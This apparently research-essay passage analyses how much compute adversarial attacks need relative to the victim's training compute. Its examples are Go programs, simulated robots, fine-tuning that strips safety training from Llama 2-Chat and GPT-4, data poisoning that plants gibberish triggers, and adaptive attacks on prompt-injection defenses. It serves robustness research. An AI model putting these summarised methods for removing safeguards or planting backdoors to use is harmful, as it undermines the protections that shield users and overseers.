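- Success rates at several levels of attack compute, so that readers can pick the level that matters to them.

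## Whether cheap attacks on expensive systems are a general pattern

The KataGo attack used between a tenth and a seventh of the victim's training compute, and attacks on other systems might need a similarly small share. Tseng and colleagues think the Go results are a bad sign for other AI systems, because Go ought to be one of the easiest places to build a robust one. The best Go programs play far better than any human, whereas in 2024 image classifiers and language models often struggled to beat people even on ordinary inputs. An attacker in Go can choose only among legal moves. Go is also already a contest, so a program shouldn't have to give up much playing strength to become harder to beat. The defenders also knew what to defend against, since people can learn the ring attack, copy it and teach a novice to stop it.

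All three defenses still lost to new adversaries, most of which were trained with a small fraction of the victim's compute. Tseng and colleagues describe this as a balance "favoring attackers" and expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, draws the same conclusion but adds that the new attacks took more training compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

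The argument works only if Go favours the defender. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. After beating it, they acknowledged that Go programs might instead be "unusually vulnerable". More results from Go can't settle which is true, so the evidence has to come from attacks on other kinds of system.

### Simulated robots and AlphaZero

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that compete in pairs. The games were a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and a game in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. Another team had trained the robots by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps, the moments at which a robot observes and acts. With only black-box access, the attackers trained each adversary against a frozen victim for 20 million timesteps, 1.5% to 2.9%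 of the victim's total (own calculation).

In the running game, the adversarial blocker stays on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. When the runner could not see the blocker's position, it beat the adversary 99% of the time but did worse against ordinary blockers. The adversary therefore wins because of what the runner sees, not because it blocks well.

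The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It won 88% of matches against one victim but only 62% and 45% against two others, less than ordinary opponents managed. It did badly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary with a simpler body has fewer ways to confuse its opponent.

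The ratio of 1.5% to 2.9% covers a single training run. The researchers trained five adversaries per victim from different random starts and reported the win rates of the best, so the full set took 7% to 15% of the victim's timesteps. They also tuned their settings with a random search of 100 samples. If each sample ran for the full 20 million timesteps, the search took 1.5 to 2.9 times as many timesteps as training a victim (own calculations). An attacker who copies the published settings can skip the search, and the victims' totals probably exclude their own developers' tuning. Each adversary took only about eight hours to train on four processor cores.

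Training the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The same attack method then produced new adversaries that won at least as often as the first, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over them. This cycle of defense and renewed attack therefore predates the Go studies. But these robots were below human level, so they might have been vulnerable only because their abilities were limited. The attacks on KataGo tested whether a far more capable victim would also fail.

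Timbers and colleagues attacked two Go agents trained by the AlphaZero method. Their adversary won about 20% of games against the weaker agent and 40% against the stronger one, which won 77% of the games between the two. When they started with a victim that searched a single position and raised its search in stages to 800, the adversary's win rate reached about 90%. Wang and colleagues give the win rates from the same work as 90% against a victim without search and 65% against one using 800 visits.

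The study gives no compute ratio. Each experiment ran on about 132 of Google's TPU chips, but the paper doesn't report for how long, or how much compute the victims had used. One possible comparison is by learning steps, or updates to the network. The adversary took 100,000, which is 12.5% of AlphaZero's usual 800,000. If each of the seven stages of increasing search took 100,000 steps, the figure for the 90% result would be 87.5% (own calculations). Learning steps are a poor guide to compute here, because 128 of the 132 chips were playing games.

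### Removing safety training

An attacker who has a language model's weights can fine-tune it on harmful examples to stop it refusing requests, without having to search for a clever prompt. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this to Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model for less than $200 on one GPU. The fine-tuned model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks and kept its general abilities.

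Fine-tuning and pretraining take about the same number of FLOPs per token, so the compute ratio is roughly the number of fine-tuning tokens, over all passes, divided by the number of pretraining tokens. Lermen and colleagues' $200 budget would rent an Nvidia A100 for about 31 hours at $6.50 an hour, a price from the same year. Running at peak speed, the chip would perform about 3.5 × 10^19 operations in that time. Meta pretrained the model on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, so the ratio is roughly 0.004% (own calculation). With a cheaper GPU rental, the same budget would cover a few times more compute.

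That hourly price comes from *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), which estimates that removing GPT-4's safety training cost under $245. The attackers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and had no access to the weights. Writing the prompts accounted for $135 of the estimate, at a student's wage of $17 an hour, and the fine-tuning for only $63. A ratio based on compute would therefore leave out most of the attack's cost.

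These attacks soon needed much less compute. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that removing the safety training from models of similar ability took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 estimate is a little over 200 GPU-hours for Llama-65B, which took more than 116 GPU-years to train, a ratio of about 0.02% (own calculation). The later fall came from better attack methods, so a ratio published in 2022 would have greatly overestimated what an attacker needed in 2024.

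Pretraining is a questionable denominator here because the attacker wants to keep nearly everything the model learned in pretraining and undo only a short final stage, safety training. In the experiments in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), safety training took about ten hours on eight GPUs and harmful fine-tuning took about three minutes. If both used the same GPUs, the attack used 0.5% as much compute as safety training (own calculation). That is still a small fraction, but it is more than a hundred times the 0.004% for Llama 2-Chat.

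### Poisoning the training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts before the victim model is finished, planting documents where developers are likely to collect training data, such as the public web. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model took about 470 times as much compute to train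 as the smallest, but its poisoned share was 22 times smaller (own calculation).

Generating random text takes almost no compute, and the developer unknowingly does the training, so the ratio of attack compute to training compute is close to zero. This ratio is a poor measure of the attack's difficulty, because the hard part is getting the documents into the training data.

The number of documents also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests after a trigger. The effect may not last, though. In another experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a model's response to a trigger that made it switch from English to German.

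### Comparing the domains

The table omits attacks with no available ratio. The author calculated the ratios for the robots, AlphaZero and the two fine-tuned models.

| Victim | What the attacker gets | What the ratio compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | An opponent that wins 97% of games (4,096 visits) | Training compute | 10% to 14% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | An opponent that wins 56% of games (65,536 visits) | Training compute | 9% |
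| KataGo after nine rounds of defense | An opponent that wins 42% of games (65,536 visits) | Training compute | 26% |
| Simulated two-legged robots | An opponent that wins 45% to 88% of matches | Training timesteps, one run | 1.5% to 2.9% |
| AlphaZero Go agents | An opponent that wins 20% or 40% of games | Learning steps | 12.5%, if the victims had the usual 800,000 |
| Pythia spam classifiers | A wrong answer on one email, half the time | FLOPs per email ÷ pretraining FLOPs | 0.0001% |
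| Llama 2-Chat 70B | A copy that rarely refuses | Estimated FLOPs ÷ pretraining FLOPs | About 0.004% |
| A safety-trained language model | A copy with its safeguards weakened | Running time ÷ safety-training time | 0.5% |
| A 13-billion-parameter language model | A hidden trigger for gibberish | Poisoned tokens ÷ all training tokens | 0.00016% |

In the Go and robot rows, the attacker gets a trained opponent that can beat the victim repeatedly. Those ratios run from 1.5% to 26%, a fairly narrow range given how different the systems are. The language-model ratios are far lower, but they cover different kinds of success, from one wrong answer about an email to a permanently altered copy of a model.

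The rows are also only partly independent evidence for a common range. All the victims in the Go and robot rows learned by self-play. Adam Gleave, who led the robot study, also worked on both KataGo studies, and Wang and colleagues built their attack on his earlier method. Only the AlphaZero result comes from a separate group, and its ratio is the least certain.

### Selection and large denominators

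Attacks that use little compute may be overrepresented in the published record. Researchers have little reason to write up an attack that failed, or to keep training an adversary once it has used more compute than the victim's training did. If everyone stopped at 30% of the victim's compute, every published success would have used at most 30%, no matter how many systems had withstood attack.

Budgets have a similar effect. Suppose a university group had as much compute as the KataGo attack used, 2,223 V100 GPU-days, and attacked a model that took 10^25 FLOPs to train. Even if every chip ran at its peak of about 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, any attack the group found would have used at most 0.24% of the model's training compute (own calculation).

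Some failures have been published. Gleave and colleagues reported poor results with four-legged robots, and Tseng and colleagues reported adversaries that stalled. But both papers also reported successful attacks.

Papers on defenses have the opposite bias, because a new defense looks better when attacks on it fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to correct for it.

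Large denominators also make attacks look cheap. To tell whether attackers are really gaining, one has to know how attack compute, A, grows with the victim's training compute, C. Suppose A is proportional to C^β. Then:

compute ratio = A ÷ C, which is proportional to C^(β − 1)

When training compute increases tenfold, the ratio falls to a tenth of its previous value if β is 0 and to about a third if β is 0.5. It stays the same if β is 1 and rises if β is larger (own calculations). The offense-defense slope differs from this ratio because it includes only the compute a defender uses to resist attacks.

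Even a falling ratio doesn't prove that larger victims are easier to attack. Suppose a gradient attack on a language model always needs the same number of steps, so the attack's compute grows in proportion to the model's parameter count. If developers increase the training data in the same proportion, as they often do, pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count. β is then 0.5, and the ratio falls even though larger models take just as many steps to attack (own calculation).

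Establishing a general pattern therefore requires attacks with the same target on a series of increasingly large victims. Souly and colleagues come close to this, and their β is about 0 for the attacker's own compute. The Pythia experiments also cover a wide range of sizes, but the number of steps needed grew with size on only some tasks. No such series exists for Go or the robots.

### Defenses that raised the cost

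Some defenses have forced attackers to use more compute. When Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against a defended KataGo, each percentage point of win rate took more compute than it had against the undefended one. They think attacking KataGo could plausibly become computationally infeasible with much more adversarial training. Although their main conclusion is more pessimistic, Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. They therefore think a Go program might become fully robust by training on a large enough collection of attacks, though finding those attacks is the bottleneck.

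For language models, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a defense in which developers filter the pretraining data so that the model doesn't learn certain dangerous material. An attacker then has to teach the model this material instead of just removing its tendency to refuse. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. That would be 0.1% of pretraining compute for a model pretrained on 300 billion tokens, or 0.003% for one pretrained on 10.5 trillion (own calculation).

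*Deep Ignorance* also explains why this may not deter anyone. A person who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more, and the extra steps take little compute. When the ratio of attack compute to training compute is very small, an attacker may still be able to run the attack after the ratio rises a hundredfold.

Other defenses against fine-tuning have fared worse, as *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports. *TamperBench* (2026) criticises the tests of such defenses because researchers use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. Until they agree on a standard, it will be hard to tell which defenses make attacks harder and by how much.

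Poker is the clearest exception to the pattern. Many poker programs use counterfactual regret minimization, which repeatedly adjusts a strategy towards the choices that would have done better. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the average strategy moves towards an equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run. In small games, Timbers and colleagues saw exploitability approach zero as the number of adjustments grew. No amount of attack compute gains more than a tiny edge against a program very close to equilibrium, so the compute ratio for winning by a larger margin is effectively infinite.

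This guarantee is hard to extend to large games. Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 10^14 decision points, few enough for researchers to calculate exploitability exactly. The no-limit version has about 10^160. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong no-limit program. The adversary won 1.26 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), while a player who folded every hand would lose 0.75 (own calculation). Slumbot's developer had also used counterfactual regret minimization, so the method alone does not make a program robust in a game this large.

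Wang and colleagues suggest a related approach for Go. Researchers have scaled equilibrium-seeking methods to Stratego, whose game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's. Nobody has reported the compute needed to exploit a strong Go program trained this way.

### Whether larger networks would be robust

People have argued on internet forums about whether the weakness would disappear in larger networks. Some think it might. They point out that KataGo's network is tiny compared with language models, and they see the long series of broken defenses as a sign that small networks may be incapable of robustness. They also cite a mathematical theory based on isoperimetry, a geometric property of many high-dimensional data distributions.

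According to the theory, a network needs roughly d times as many parameters to fit its training data smoothly as it needs merely to fit the data, where d is the number of values that describe each input. A smooth fit means that a small change to the input changes the output only a little. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, although the effective number may be much lower because neighbouring pixels are similar. On this view, most of the networks that researchers have tried to defend were too small to succeed.

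Their opponents reply that comparing the parameter counts of a Go program and a language model is misleading because the tasks are so different, and that the failure of small networks is no evidence that large ones will succeed. They also say that in image classification, extra data helps with natural changes in the images, but adversarial training improves robustness to deliberate attacks much more than extra data does.

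The theory doesn't settle the argument, because it shows that a smooth network must be large but not that ordinary training will make a large network smooth. It also covers only small changes to an input, whereas the adversary in the ring attack leads KataGo into whole positions that it misjudges. A network could therefore be smooth in this sense and still lose (the author's own inference). In the later Pythia results, size helped only on some tasks, which doesn't fully support either side.

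### Why attackers might have the advantage

One explanation is that an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's flaw-finding model, the effort an attacker needs therefore rises slowly as the defender starts finding flaws, and steeply once the defender has found most of them.

On this account, the ratio should fall as victims grow, unless ordinary training removes flaws about as fast as training compute increases. It should rise sharply if a defender ever covers every flaw. But this account omits the possibility that a victim's flaws change during training. Wang and colleagues found that the attack on the final KataGo network also worked on a network from a quarter of the way through training, but not on an even earlier one. An attack on that earliest network failed against the two later ones. KataGo's training seems to have removed one weakness and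 created another.

Another explanation, which Tseng and colleagues suspect for Go, is that self-play leaves some positions unexplored. Gleave and colleagues describe the result as a local equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy slightly, although a completely different strategy might win easily. An adversary that starts from a random network isn't confined to small changes, so it can find that strategy.

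If this is right, longer self-play adds to the victim's training compute without closing the gap, so the ratio of attack compute to training compute falls almost in proportion. A change in training method should raise the ratio even with the same total compute. Wang and colleagues mention training against a varied population of opponents as one candidate, though it would take more compute than ordinary self-play. They also note that self-play probably removes the easy exploits, leaving flaws that take more compute to find.

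The robot experiments partly support this explanation. In the running game and in sumo, opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so beating those victims took something more specific than unfamiliar behaviour. In the penalty shootout, the same simple opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so some of those victims failed against almost anything unfamiliar. Self-play can't explain the language-model results, however, because those models learned mainly from text, and attacks on them also take little compute.

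The attacker may also have the advantage because the victim stays fixed while the attacker adapts. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses, two of which try to protect a model from instructions hidden in outside text. One marks the text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request. Standard attacks on these two defenses succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a search that adjusted its attempts to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who beat every defense they were given.

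Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of compute, so their study can't provide compute ratios. They wanted to know whether each defense works, not how much compute it takes to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day offers no real security. A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would do about 9 × 10^22 operations in that time, which is less than 1% of a training run of 10^25 operations (own calculation). Someone measuring attack compute might still consider a defense that lasts a day a great improvement over one that can be broken in minutes.

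If the fixed victim is the main problem, the ratio should depend more on how often developers update their systems than on the systems' size, because attackers must search again after each update that defeats the previous attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. Poisoning doesn't fit this explanation, since the attacker acts before training ends, when the developer can still respond.

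The attacker's own ability may matter as well. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) studied language models that try to jailbreak other language models. It measures the gap between them with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning:

capability gap = log(a ÷ (1 − a)) − log(t ÷ (1 − t))

Here a is the attacker's score and t is the target's. For each target, the log-odds of a successful jailbreak rise roughly linearly as the gap moves in the attacker's favour. If the target's score goes from 80% to 90%, an attacker that scored 50% must reach about 69% to keep the same gap (own calculation). The study also predicts that human testers will become less effective once models surpass human ability. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people could still beat the defenses of 2025.

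Of these accounts, the capability gap gives the most reason to expect the ratio to stop falling. An attacker who has to train a model nearly as capable as the victim needs more compute whenever the victim's developers use more, so β could be close to 1. But few attackers would train such a model themselves. An attacker who downloads or rents one needs only enough compute to run it, and the ratio then depends on how far the models available to attackers lag behind the best.
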